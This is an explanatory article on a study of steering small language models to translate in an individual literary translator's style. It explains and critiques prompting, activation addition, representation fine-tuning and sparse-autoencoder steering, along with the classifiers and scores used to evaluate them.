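# Gabriele Sarti's work on steering language models to translate in a particular translator's style

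## What a translator's style is and how the study measures it

Machine translation personalization means making a translation system write as a particular person would. Usually the person's preference has a name, such as formal address. Daniel Scalena, Gabriele Sarti and three colleagues asked whether a language model can handle a harder case, picking up one literary translator's style from about 20 sample paragraphs when nobody has described that style.

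Scalena, Sarti and colleagues released *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* as a preprint in May 2025 and published a revised version under the same title in March 2026, at the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL). Scalena and Sarti share first authorship, and their co-authors are Arianna Bisazza, Elisabetta Fersini and Malvina Nissim. Most of the group worked at the University of Groningen.

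A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. It computes these probabilities in a few dozen layers, which are stages that run one after another. For every piece of the text so far, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next layer. The model's weights, which are set during training, determine how each layer transforms the activations.

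Prompting and steering can both change what a trained model writes without changing its weights. Prompting changes the input text, while steering changes the model's activations as it generates text. In zero-shot prompting, the user only asks for a translation and gets the model's default one, which the paper labels MT. In multi-shot prompting, the user first supplies demonstrations, which are source paragraphs paired with translations in the wanted style. Both prompting and steering can work from examples alone, without a description of what the examples have in common.

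### From formality to a translator's manner

Sarti first worked on an easier version of this problem, controlling attributes that have names, such as formality and gender. During an internship at Amazon, he worked on a prompting method for this, described in *RAMP* (Sarti, Htut and colleagues, 2023). If the user wants "You're welcome" in formal French, the method retrieves the most similar sentences from a labelled collection and puts them into the prompt with their formal translations. After each translation, it adds a line pointing out the words that make it formal, such as the Italian "Le". With 16 examples and BLOOM, a model with 175 billion parameters, accuracy on gender rose from 0.748 (with randomly chosen, unmarked examples) to 0.817 by a word-matching measure. Accuracy on formality rose from 0.930 to 0.973.

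Sarti and colleagues chose the term "attribute" over "style" because they thought gender was hardly a style. A more important limit is that their method requires someone to have already marked the words that make each example formal. No such marking exists for an individual translator's style, and it isn't obvious what one would mark.

Other researchers had tried to imitate individual translators by training on their work. Kenny and Winters (2024), in *Customization, Personalization and Style in Literary Machine Translation*, describe a system that Damien Hansen trained on six fantasy novels, all written by one author and translated by one person. That much text is hard to get. Much of the appeal of the newer approach is that it needs only twenty paragraphs, which someone could type in an afternoon.

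RAMP and the steering study make up the second part of *From Insights to Impact*, the thesis for which Sarti (2025) received his doctorate from Groningen on 11 December 2025. The thesis is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and whether its findings are of practical use in translation. In a summary with the same title, Sarti (2026) explains that the first part measures how translation models use context and the third takes the work to professional translators. The European Association for Machine Translation chose the thesis from four candidates for its 2025 best thesis award (EAMT, 2026).

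### One line of Pinocchio

In Carlo Collodi's *Pinocchio*, a man throws a donkey into the sea and pulls out a wooden puppet. The puppet explains, "*Sarà l'effetto dell'acqua del mare. Il mare ne fa di questi scherzi*."

Scalena and colleagues print this line with two published English translations, labeled H1 and H2 (the labels also refer to the translators). H1 has "The salt water must have done it," and then "The sea plays funny tricks." H2 has "It must have been the effect of sea-water," after which the sea "makes extraordinary changes". Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, produced "It will be the effect of the sea water," and then "The sea makes of these jokes" by default.

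Gemma's version has two errors that have little to do with taste. It translates *sarà* as "will be", but Italian also uses the future tense for guesses, and here the word means "it must be". It also says "makes of these jokes", which isn't English. The larger Gemma 2 9B improves this phrase to "plays these tricks" but keeps "will be". The two human translators agree about the meaning but differ in almost everything else. H1 sounds like somebody telling a story aloud, while H2 keeps Collodi's noun, "effect", and makes his joke flatter and more dignified.

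So competence alone would be enough to tell the humans from the small model here. Only the difference between H1 and H2 needs something like style to explain it. The study's measurements include both differences, which should be kept separate.

### The books

Separating a translator's style from the text itself requires several translations of the same text. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAR3, a dataset of about 121,000 paragraphs from 118 works in 19 source languages, each with at least two human translations into English.

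Translators split and merge sentences freely, so the team used Google Translate to align the versions. They machine-translated every source text, matched the sentences of each human translation to Google's by similarity of meaning, and regrouped the result by the paragraphs of the original. They then discarded likely mismatches, including any paragraph where one English version had more than three times as many words as another. Finally, they kept at most half of each human translation's paragraphs and shuffled them so that nobody could rebuild a copyrighted book.

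Because of these choices, the data only captures style within a paragraph, which in PAR3 averages about three sentences. It excludes habits that show only over a chapter, as well as translators' most drastic cuts and expansions.

Scalena and colleagues used one book from each of seven source languages. They describe all seven as novels, though the Dutch one is Anne Frank's diary.

| Source language | Book | Training paragraphs | Validation | Test | Classifier accuracy (Gemma 2 2B / Gemma 2 9B / Llama 3.1 8B) |
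|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | *Pinocchio* | 745 | 82 | 107 | 78% / 85% / 80% |
| French | *Around the World in Eighty Days* | 829 | 92 | 120 | 88% / 87% / 90% |
| Dutch | *The Diary of a Young Girl* | 769 | 85 | 110 | 79% / 78% / 82% |
| German | *Beware of Pity* | 606 | 67 | 96 | 89% / 90% / 84% |
| Russian | *Crime and Punishment* | 1,517 | 168 | 224 | 92% / 90% / 91% |
| Japanese | *No Longer Human* | 652 | 40 | 81 | 76% / 79% / 76% |
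| Chinese | *Dream of the Red Chamber* | 694 | 76 | 92 | 99% / 98% / 98% |

Every paragraph has three English versions: H1, H2 and the default translation by the model under test. The study tests three small models, the two Gemmas and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team set aside another 20 paragraphs per book as examples for the prompting and steering methods.

### The style classifier

The last column of the table concerns the study's main tool for measuring style, a set of classifiers. Nobody can write down a rule for sounding like H1, so the team trained classifiers to tell the three versions apart. They started from XLM-RoBERTa-large, an existing neural network that converts text in many languages into numbers, and tuned it to label English paragraphs as H1, H2 or MT. The classifier receives only the English text, without the source. Each training paragraph supplies one example of every label,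 for an average of about 2,490 labelled texts per book. Default translations differ from model to model, so the team trained a separate classifier for each combination of book and model, 21 in all.

On test paragraphs not used in training, accuracy ranged from 76% to 99% and averaged about 86%, compared with 33% for guessing.

That baseline is somewhat low for judging whether the classifiers can tell the two translators apart. A classifier that always recognized machine text but guessed at random between H1 and H2 would score 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 67%. More generally, if a classifier with overall accuracy *a* never errs on machine text, it credits a share (3*a* − 1)/2 of the human paragraphs to the right translator. That share is 79% for the average accuracy of 86%, and 64% for the weakest Japanese classifier, compared with 50% for random guessing. These are lower bounds, because any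 error on machine text would mean that the classifier did better on the human paragraphs. Scalena and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by label, so only the bounds can be calculated. They leave little doubt that the Chinese classifiers separate the two translators, but the evidence for Japanese is much weaker.

High accuracy also doesn't show which features distinguish the translators. In the sample that the paper prints from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, H1 uses "thy fate" and "thou wilt", while H2 writes recognizably modern English. A classifier that only detected archaic English could score very well on that pair. In other books, quotation marks, the spelling of characters' names or the hyphen in "sea-water" might also distinguish the translators. These are all real regularities in a translator's text, but it is less clear whether a reader would count them as the translator's style.

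Two annotators labelled 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* as human or machine translation and were right about 60% of the time, while the *Pinocchio* classifiers scored 78 to 85%. Scalena and colleagues report the annotators' result in a footnote that appears in the May 2025 version of the paper but not in the EACL version.

The gap between those figures isn't a fair comparison of the classifiers with the annotators. The annotators' task was easier in that they had only two labels to choose from, so guessing would have got them 50%, and they never had to tell H1 from H2. But the classifiers had trained on 745 paragraphs in three versions each, and the footnote mentions no training for the annotators. With 100 paragraphs, chance alone can also move a score by about ten points in either direction, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

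People can notice differences between human and machine translation. When Thai and colleagues showed professional literary translators a human translation and a Google translation side by side, the translators preferred the human one 84% of the time. The study used Google Translate as it was in 2022, and comparing two versions is easier than judging one alone, but the result suggests that the 60% depends a lot on how the question was set up. Neither team asked people to tell one human translator from another.

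### Four scores

The classifier gives each paragraph three probabilities that add up to 1. Scalena and colleagues derive three scores from these probabilities. The H score is the probability of either human, p(H1) + p(H2), and measures how human the text looks. The P score is the probability of the target translator alone. The flip rate is the share of test paragraphs whose most probable label changes from MT to the target after a method is applied.

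For example, a default translation might have probabilities of 0.5 for MT, 0.3 for H1 and 0.2 for H2, with H1 as the target. Its H score is 0.5, its P score is 0.3 and its label is MT. If a steering method changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, the H score rises to 0.7, the P score rises to 0.45 and the label becomes H1, so the paragraph counts as a flip. If the new probabilities are instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the text looks more human but no more like H1, because the H score rises to 0.7 while the P score stays at 0.3, and the label becomes H2.

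H and P are averages of probabilities, although the paper calls them accuracies. A P score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the outputs passed for the target translator's work.

A three-label classifier also has no "none of these" option, so it divides its probabilities among those labels even when a text is unlike anything in its training data. At extreme steering strengths, some classifiers labelled gibberish as human.

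The study therefore needs a separate check on quality, and it uses Comet, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Comet takes in the source, the output and a reference translation, and higher scores are better. One weakness is that the reference here is the target translator's own version of the paragraph. If the target is H1, an output with "The salt water must have done it" will match the reference closely, and an equally good output in H2's words will match it less well. Comet scores therefore partly reflect the same imitation that the P score measures. A method could convey the meaning a little less accurately, match H1's wording a little more closely, and get the same score. Scoring the same outputs against the other translator's text as well would have helped to separate quality from imitation.

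Thai and colleagues tested three automatic metrics (BLEU, BLEURT and BLONDE) on literary paragraphs, and none could reliably distinguish human translations from Google's. Two of them scored Google's higher. Comet was not among the three, but like BLEURT it is a neural network trained on human ratings, so it is probably best used to detect broken output and not to judge literary quality.

### Style beyond one book

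Translation scholars mean more by "style" than a pattern a classifier can detect. Kenny and Winters complain that machine translation research uses the term so vaguely that a "style" may be little more than the collection a text came from. They quote Gabriela Saldanha's influential definition of a translator's style as a way of translating that people can recognize across a range of the translator's work and that distinguishes that work from other translators'. The style must also form a coherent pattern, serve a discernible function, and not be explicable by the author, the source text or the constraints of language.

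The study does well on that final condition. H1 and H2 translated the same paragraphs, so the author and the source text cannot account for the difference between them. But the study provides no evidence on whether a translator can be recognized across a range of translations, because each classifier was trained and tested on paragraphs from the same book. Thai and colleagues had avoided this problem by assigning whole books to either training or testing, so that a system could not inflate its score by memorizing the names or stylistic patterns of a particular book. Scalena and colleagues had only one book per translator, so they had to divide the paragraphs within each book.

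Kenny and Winters's work on the German translator Hans-Christian Oeser is an example of evidence across books. They counted how often he uses *weshalb*, a less common word for "why". In twelve of his recent translations it appears about 24 times per 100,000 words, against about 7 in fiction originally written in German. When Oeser revised a machine translation of a Christopher Isherwood novel, he replaced the machine's ordinary *warum* with *weshalb* 19 times. He has called the preference one of his quirks. The steering study had no way to detect a habit that a translator keeps across different authors.

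Saldanha's definition is arguably too strict. Sun argues in *Towards a more comprehensive theoretical framework for translator style* that scholars have neglected how a translator's way of working varies between works and changes over time. On this view, H1's way of translating *Pinocchio* is a legitimate subject in its own right. It may also be all that some users need, such as someone who wants the second half of a book to read like the first.

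It is a separate question whether 20 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* would let a model translate another book as H1 would have. Testing this would require a second book by the same translator, and someone else's translation of that book for comparison. PAR3 contains 27 Russian works, so it may well already include a suitable pair.

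## How the prompting and steering methods work

A model has to learn the differences between H1 and H2 from the 20 paragraphs per book that Scalena and colleagues set aside as examples. They compared two ways of using these examples in a prompt with three ways of using them to steer the model. Their baseline was zero-shot prompting.

### Prompting

Every method starts from the same instruction, which asks for only an English translation. Several methods also aim to move the output away from the default translation.

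The multi-shot prompt presents its 20 demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation in which the user asks for each translation and the model replies with the translator's version. The prompt doesn't mention style or include default translations as examples of what to avoid.

The other prompting method replaces the demonstrations with written guidelines. The team gave GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, the source, the default translation and the target translator's version of all 20 paragraphs. They then asked GPT-4o for a short list of guidelines on matters such as vocabulary, sentence structure, tone and punctuation, without specific examples. After checking by hand that no guideline copied text from the paragraphs, the team added the list to an otherwise zero-shot prompt for the small model.

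Some of these guidelines look useful. For one translation of *Crime and Punishment*, GPT-4o recommended "Use contractions and familiar phrasing", along with dashes and ellipses for emotional effect. But for *Beware of Pity*, a novel by Stefan Zweig, it wrote "Avoid overly technical jargon unless necessary" and recommended a balance between "academic rigor and narrative engagement", which is advice for a different kind of book. The ban on specific examples also makes it hard to pass on a preference for a particular word, like Oeser's *weshalb*. So if this method does badly, GPT-4o's descriptions may be the reason, and a good critic's description might do better.

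### Activation addition

Activation addition (ActAdd) is the simplest of the steering methods. It takes the activations that the model computes for the translator's versions of the 20 paragraphs, at one layer, and averages them. It does the same for the default translations and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a list of differences, *v*, called a steering vector. While the model translates a new paragraph, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the activation *z* at the same layer:

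z′ = z + αv

Suppose one number in the activation averages 1.5 for H1's text and 1.0 for the default text. The difference is 0.5, so with α = 2 the method adds 1.0 to that number. Both averages cover the same 20 source paragraphs, so the subtraction should remove most of what concerns the story. The method assumes that a property such as a style corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space, so that moving the activation along that direction produces more of the property.

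Three members of the team, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, had already used this kind of steering in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) to control the language, safety and formality of Mistral 7B's answers, sometimes two properties at once. They found that the timing of the intervention matters. When they asked for two types of desert biomes and steered only the first step towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Steering every step with α = 1 gave fluent Italian, while α = 4 gave nonsense made of Italian words.

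They solved this by recomputing α at every step. They compared the model's probabilities for the next word with and without strong steering (α = 2), and set α to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, up to a maximum of 2. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Once the answer contains a few Italian words, the model tends to continue in Italian even without steering, so the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and α drops towards zero.

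The translation study uses a fixed α instead. For activation addition, it takes α = 2 from the 2024 paper, which offers fairly weak support for that value. In that paper, 2 was the upper limit for the varying strength. When Scalena, Sarti and Nissim steered two properties at once, they selected fixed strengths of 1 for language and informality and 1.5 for unsafe answers. They also steered many components in every layer of a different model, so there is no particular reason the same value should suit a single layer of Gemma. For their own SAE method, Scalena and colleagues chose α = 5 after trying a range of values on Gemma 2 2B. Activation addition might have done better with similar tuning.

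### Representation fine-tuning

Activation addition always adds the same vector. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) instead trains a small function that uses the current activation to compute a change to it, so the change can differ from one word to the next. Training adjusts only this function, to make the translator's wording more probable.

Scalena and colleagues trained the function on the same 20 examples as the multi-shot prompt, going through them 100 times. They gave it a rank of 4, so it can move the activation along only four of the thousands of available directions. The low rank keeps the number of trained values small, but with 100 passes over 20 paragraphs, the function could still easily fit peculiarities of those paragraphs.

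### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector changes every number in the activation, including those that differ between the two sets of examples for reasons unrelated to style. Changing only the parts relevant to style would be better, but individual numbers are poorly suited to this because each contributes to many unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network meant to find more suitable parts. It rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers called latents, most of them zero, and can turn the list back into an activation.

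In the May 2025 version of the paper, Scalena and colleagues give formulas for the two halves of an SAE. With simpler letters, they are:

h(z) = ReLU((z − b)W + c)

ẑ = h(z)D + b

The first formula, the encoder, subtracts a list of constants *b* from the activation *z*, multiplies the result by a matrix *W* and adds more constants, *c*. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The second formula, the decoder, multiplies the latents by another matrix, *D*, and adds *b* back to get ẑ, an approximate copy of the original activation. Some SAEs replace ReLU with another function, such as JumpReLU or TopK (*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, 2026).

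Training has to balance an accurate copy against a small number of active latents. It usually minimizes the squared difference between *z* and ẑ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*). The penalty pushes most latents to zero. Researchers have found that many of the latents that remain active correspond to something recognizable in the text.

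Each latent has its own row of *D*, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction and adds up the results. Latents are convenient for steering because raising one by 3 adds three times its direction to the decoded activation and leaves the other latents' contributions unchanged.

### Choosing the latents

Contrastive SAE steering, the team's own method, starts with 20 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same source paragraph, one with the target translator's version and the other with the default translation. The method records the model's activation at the last position of each prompt, where the model has processed everything before it. These activations come from the layer where simple classifiers called probes could best detect style in a separate test. The SAE's encoder then turns each of the 40 activations into a list of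 latents.

The method then has to find the latents that best separate the two kinds of prompt, and it ranks them by mutual information. The mutual information between two quantities is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If *X* is a latent's value and *Y* is the label of the prompt (translator or default), it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

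where the sum runs over every combination of value and label. With 20 prompts of each kind, guessing the label is like guessing a coin toss, and the uncertainty is one bit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only whether a latent is active matters. A latent that is active in all 20 translator prompts and in none of the default ones scores 1 bit, because it settles the label. A latent active in 15 translator prompts and 5 default ones scores about 0.19 bits, and one that is active equally often in both scores zero.

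Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) developed this way of ranking latents in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They wanted to control whether a model answers from a document in its prompt or from facts memorized in training when the two conflict. A high score doesn't show which of the two behaviours a latent is associated with, so they also compared its average activation for each. In the translation study, Scalena and colleagues promote latents with a higher average for the translator's text and demote those with a higher average for the default text. They keep the 40 highest-scoring latents, although their wording leaves it unclear whether this means 40 in total or 40 of each kind.

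Forty data points are not many for choosing among thousands of latents. If a latent unrelated to style is active in 20 of the 40 prompts, the chance that those 20 split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.4%. Among 10,000 such latents, about 38 would split that unevenly by chance, which is nearly enough to fill the list.

The real situation is probably better than this, because most latents are inactive on most texts, which leaves fewer serious candidates. The two prompts in a pair also share a source paragraph, so latents that track its content should be active in both. And if 40 or more latents separate the two sides almost perfectly, latents that score well only by chance won't make the list. But the paper reports no test of whether a different 20 paragraphs from the same book would produce the same 40 latents.

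A latent that reliably distinguishes the two kinds of text can also be a poor choice for steering, because the latents active when a model processes H1's prose are not necessarily the ones that make it produce such prose. Liu and colleagues tested how well statistical rankings predict steering success on Gemma 2 2B, using three other tasks and four ranking methods, including the one based on mutual information. They kept the 50 highest-ranked latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. They repeated this 32 times, and some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100.

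Some of 32 random sets would probably beat even a good ranking by luck, so this isn't a strong result by itself. Liu and colleagues also explain it by proposing that SAEs often split one concept among several similar latents, some of which score low despite being useful. When they added such latents to the set chosen by mutual information, the success rate on Gemma 2 2B rose from 71.3% to 75.5% for reducing toxic language and from 44.4% to 46.4% for changing sentiment. The ranking seems to be a reasonable first pass that misses some useful latents.

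### Changing the latents

While the model translates a new paragraph, the method encodes the model's activation and adjusts the chosen latents. If a promoted latent is below its average under the translator's examples, the method raises it to that average. If a demoted latent is above its average under the default translations, the method lowers it to that average. All other latents keep their values. The method then decodes the latents and uses α to set the strength of the result.

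For example, suppose a promoted latent has a value of 1.0 and a floor of 4.0, a demoted one has a value of 5.0 and a ceiling of 3.0, and a third, not selected in the ranking, has a value of 2.0. The adjusted values are 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. Each latent's contribution to the activation then depends on what α multiplies. The last two columns of this table give the effective size of that contribution under two possible rules, with α = 5 and assuming no errors in the SAE's copy.

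| Latent | Original value | Adjusted value | α multiplies everything | α multiplies only the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted (floor 4.0) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Demoted (ceiling 3.0) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 | −5.0 |
| Not chosen | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Algorithm 1, the paper's pseudocode for the method, decodes the adjusted latents, multiplies the whole result by α and replaces the original activation with it. In the example, the demoted latent's contribution triples, from 5.0 to 15.0, and that of a latent unrelated to style grows fivefold. Even if no latent needed adjusting, the new activation would be about five times the old one.

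If the program follows the pseudocode, raising α mostly weakens the later layers and does little to change the balance between promoted and demoted latents, which makes it a strange way to control the strength of a style. Gemma and Llama rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer's calculations, so multiplying all of it by 5 barely affects what the next layer computes. But each layer adds its output to the activation that passes through it, and that output counts for only a fifth as much when the activation is five times as large.

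Zhao and colleagues decode what they want to add and what they want to remove, then add only the difference, multiplied by α, to the original activation. They explain that they didn't replace the activation with a decoded one because the SAE's copy loses information, and that replacing it gave nearly zero accuracy in their experiments. Scalena and colleagues nevertheless got fluent translations at α = 5, using SAEs from the same collection for Gemma 2 9B. Their program may differ from their pseudocode, but the number of edited layers could also explain the result. Zhao and colleagues edited six layers of that model, where errors could accumulate, while Scalena and colleagues edited one. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code, in the repository DanielSc4/steering-for-personalization, before relying on the printed version.

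Another problem with the pseudocode is that it applies the floor and then the ceiling to every latent. If a promoted latent averages 4.0 for the translator and 1.0 for the default, the floor raises it to 4.0 and the ceiling then lowers it to 1.0. The procedure makes sense only if promoted latents have just a floor and demoted ones just a ceiling, which is how Scalena and colleagues describe it in the text of the May 2025 version.

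Even on that reading, the ceiling is rather mild, because it removes only activity above a demoted latent's average in default translations. If that average is 3.0, a latent at 5.0 drops to 3.0 and one at 3.0 stays there. Zhao and colleagues' rule subtracts up to the whole average, so with α = 1 it would take 5.0 to 2.0 and 3.0 to zero. A ceiling at the latent's average for the translator's text would also have been stronger. Most of the pressure towards the target style therefore probably comes from the promoted latents.

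### Contrasting one translator with the other

A latent that tracks idiomatic English might rank highly for *Pinocchio* because the contrast is with default translations like "makes of these jokes". Promoting it would make the output read more like a human translation, but no more like H1 than like H2.

Scalena and colleagues therefore tried a variant that uses the other translator's text in place of the default translation. To steer towards H1, it promotes latents that are more active for H1 and demotes those that are more active for H2. This should cancel out whatever the two translators have in common. They did the same with the written descriptions by asking GPT-4o to compare H1 with H2. The advice about contractions in *Crime and Punishment* came from one of these comparisons.

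Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that this variant is closer to what people usually mean by a translator's style. But they used the contrast with the default translation for their main results, because earlier studies had found that steering tends to work best when it contrasts the wanted behavior with what the model already does. A model that doesn't write like H2 by default may have little H2-style activity to suppress. The default translation is also more practical, because anyone with the source text and the model can produce one, whereas a second human translation of the same 20 paragraphs often doesn't exist.

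### Why these three models

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which rules out models that companies offer only as an online service. SAE steering also requires an SAE trained on the layer being steered, and training one takes a lot of computing power. The team therefore chose models for which others had already published SAEs.

The Gemma Scope collection has an SAE for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, so the team could steer at the layers its probes had picked, layer 13 in the 2B model and layer 21 in the 9B model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team had only one SAE, for layer 19. Scalena and colleagues warn that this layer may not be the best one for style, so a weak result for SAE steering on Llama could be due more to the choice of layer than to the method.

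## How well steering works compared with prompting

Contrastive SAE steering imitated a translator about as well as a prompt with 20 demonstrations. It was slightly better on the smallest model and produced text faster on all three models. But with either method, the classifier attributed only a minority of the translations to the right translator.

The table gives the averages that Scalena and colleagues report over all seven books, with each translator in turn as the target. Each cell contains the P score, the Comet score and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) generated per second.

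| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.10 / 0.69 / 39.8 | 0.08 / 0.71 / 25.7 | 0.08 / 0.70 / 25.9 |
| Written guidelines | 0.22 / 0.68 / 41.3 | 0.22 / 0.72 / 24.6 | 0.23 / 0.69 / 25.5 |
| Multi-shot prompting | 0.24 / 0.69 / 36.0 | 0.31 / 0.73 / 16.8 | 0.32 / 0.73 / 17.2 |
| Activation addition | 0.22 / 0.67 / 40.2 | 0.24 / 0.70 / 25.3 | 0.36 / 0.70 / 24.2 |
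| ReFT | 0.22 / 0.70 / 40.7 | 0.34 / 0.67 / 25.5 | 0.38 / 0.70 / 24.7 |
| Contrastive SAE steering | 0.27 / 0.70 / 41.1 | 0.33 / 0.72 / 25.1 | 0.31 / 0.72 / 23.1 |

On Gemma 2 2B, SAE steering has the best P score. On Gemma 2 9B, ReFT has a slightly higher P score, but its Comet score is 0.67, well below the default translation's 0.71, so SAE steering arguably has the better result. On Llama, SAE steering comes fourth, behind ReFT, activation addition and multi-shot prompting.

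When discussing their results in detail, Scalena and colleagues call their approach "comparable to the strong MS prompting baseline" (MS is multi-shot). This fits their table much better than their conclusion, where they write that it "outperforms prompting and alternative steering techniques". That is true for only one of the three models.

The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. The seven test sets contain 830 paragraphs, and each method translated every paragraph once per target. By a rough calculation, chance could move the gap between two methods by up to about 0.03, and the choice of the 20 example paragraphs adds more uncertainty. So the order of the top methods on the Gemma models could easily change if the experiment were repeated. ReFT's lead of 0.07 over SAE steering on Llama is harder to attribute to chance.

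SAE steering does best on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. Scalena and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of examples in a prompt, which leaves less for steering to add. This is plausible, since the P score of multi-shot prompting rises from 0.24 on the smaller Gemma to 0.31 on the larger. But Gemma 2 2B is also the only model on which they searched thoroughly for the best settings, so some of the lead may come from tuning.

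They suggest that the result on Llama was weak because the only available SAE may have been at the wrong layer. But according to the paper's appendix, ReFT intervened at the same point in the model as the other steering methods. If that was also true on Llama, then ReFT and activation addition got the two best scores at that same layer, and the problem is more likely to be the SAE or the way the method uses it.

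No method succeeds often. SAE steering changed the label from MT to the target for 19% of paragraphs on Gemma 2 2B, 29% on Gemma 2 9B and 27% on Llama, compared with 16%, 27% and 28% for multi-shot prompting. The abstract of the May 2025 version described the result as "strong personalization", which overstates it because the method usually fails to change the label.

### The right translator or just any translator

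A method can raise the P score by making the text look more human in general. The H score is the probability for either translator, so dividing P by H gives the target translator's share. A share of 0.5 means the output leans towards neither translator. Scalena and colleagues don't report this ratio, but it can be calculated from their averages.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
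|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Written guidelines | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Multi-shot prompting | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Activation addition | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| ReFT | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Contrastive SAE steering | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

On the Gemma models, SAE steering favors the right translator, who gets about 0.7 of the probability that the classifier assigns to the two translators. On Llama, the target translator's share is only 0.53, with an average probability of 0.31 compared with 0.28 for the other translator, so most of the gain there is towards human translation in general.

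Activation addition, the crudest of the steering methods, has the highest share on both Gemma models. On Gemma 2 2B, it barely makes the text look more human (H rises from 0.21 to 0.27), but P more than doubles.

The zero-shot row is a check on the figures. A zero-shot translation is the same whichever translator is the target, so the share averaged over both targets should be exactly 0.5. The two Gemma values match this within rounding. The Llama value doesn't, so at least one of the two scores behind it must be wrong or come from a different set of outputs, which makes the Llama column a little less trustworthy.

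The variant that contrasts the two translators with each other has P scores of 0.27 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.35 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 on Llama, equal to or slightly above those of the main version. Its Comet scores on the same models are 0.69, 0.73 and 0.72. Scalena and colleagues consider the two versions comparable, which is fair given the uncertainty. They give no H scores for the variant, so readers can't calculate the target's share where it would be most informative. For the written guidelines, contrasting the two translators made little difference on the Gemma models but raised the P score on Llama from 0.23 to 0.30.

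### A hungry Pinocchio

It is hard to tell from the averages what the classifier rewards, so here is one example that counts as a success. In one paragraph, Pinocchio is alone in a stable and yawns from hunger. Gemma 2 9B's default translation ends, "And, yawning, he opened a mouth that looked like an oven." With SAE steering towards H2, it ends, "As he yawned, his mouth gaped open, looking like an oven." Steering changes the classifier's label from MT to H2 and raises the Comet score from 0.80 to 0.82.

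The steered sentence is better English, but it isn't obviously closer to H2, who wrote that Pinocchio "opened a mouth that seemed as wide as an oven". H2's wording is nearer to the default translation. The steered paragraph also shares three features with H1's version that H2's lacks: a "stable door", a contraction ("he'd eaten") and a mouth that opens by itself.

For the same paragraph, the variant that contrasts the translators produced a translation that begins "The stable was then shut" and continues "He had not eaten for many hours". Both phrases match H2's word for word, and Comet rises to 0.84. This is a much more convincing imitation, perhaps suspiciously so, because the model could hardly have learned these phrases from the 20 example paragraphs, which came from elsewhere in the book. The match might be a coincidence, or the model might have seen H2's translation in its training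 data and steering might have made it more likely to reproduce it.

The classifier's labels match a reader's impression even less in a sample from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where H1's English is archaic. Gemma 2 2B, following GPT-4o's guidelines for H1, produced a poem with the phrase "thus spake", which the classifier labelled MT. The variant's output includes the modern line "Twenty years I've weighed right and wrong", and the classifier labelled it H1. Since the classifier is very accurate, it must have learned to detect something more than archaic English.

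### Turning up the strength

Scalena and colleagues tested different values of the steering strength α on Gemma 2 2B. For α up to 3, the P score stayed close to that of multi-shot prompting. Above 3, steering generally scored higher than prompting, with little loss in translation quality. The translations became less fluent from about 10, so the team chose 5.

They also tried values of α up to 150, which brought the H score close to 100% for some languages but turned the text into nonsense. For a French sentence in which a judge promises to return a sum of money, the output at α = 50 was mostly the word "goodness" repeated, and the classifier attributed it to H1. At α = 150, a line of German dialogue became a string of fused words, which the classifier attributed to H2. The Comet scores for these two outputs were 0.20 and 0.24.

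Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen latents correspond to human-like constructions, since raising them makes the classifier more confident that a human wrote the text. Another explanation is that the classifier has no "none of these" option. Nonsense doesn't resemble a default translation, so the classifier will label some of it H1 or H2.

The paper's samples favor the rival explanation. The *Pinocchio* paragraph also turned into nonsense at α = 50, as did the Chinese one at α = 150, but the classifiers labelled both MT. If the latents carried human-like features that survive in broken text, the classifiers would probably have labelled these outputs human too. And if the program follows the printed pseudocode, a very high α would produce nonsense whichever latents the method had chosen.

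The results at α = 5 still have some value because that text is fluent. But part of the rise in the H score at moderate strengths could also come from the classifier reacting to wording that is merely unusual for a default translation.

A sudden collapse at high strength also occurs with other SAE methods. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects latents whose activity correlates with success at a task. When Cho and colleagues used this method to make Gemma 2 2B refuse harmful requests, the model refused 60% of them at both the normal strength and 1.5 times that, but only 7.5% at twice the normal strength.

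### Speed and larger sets of examples

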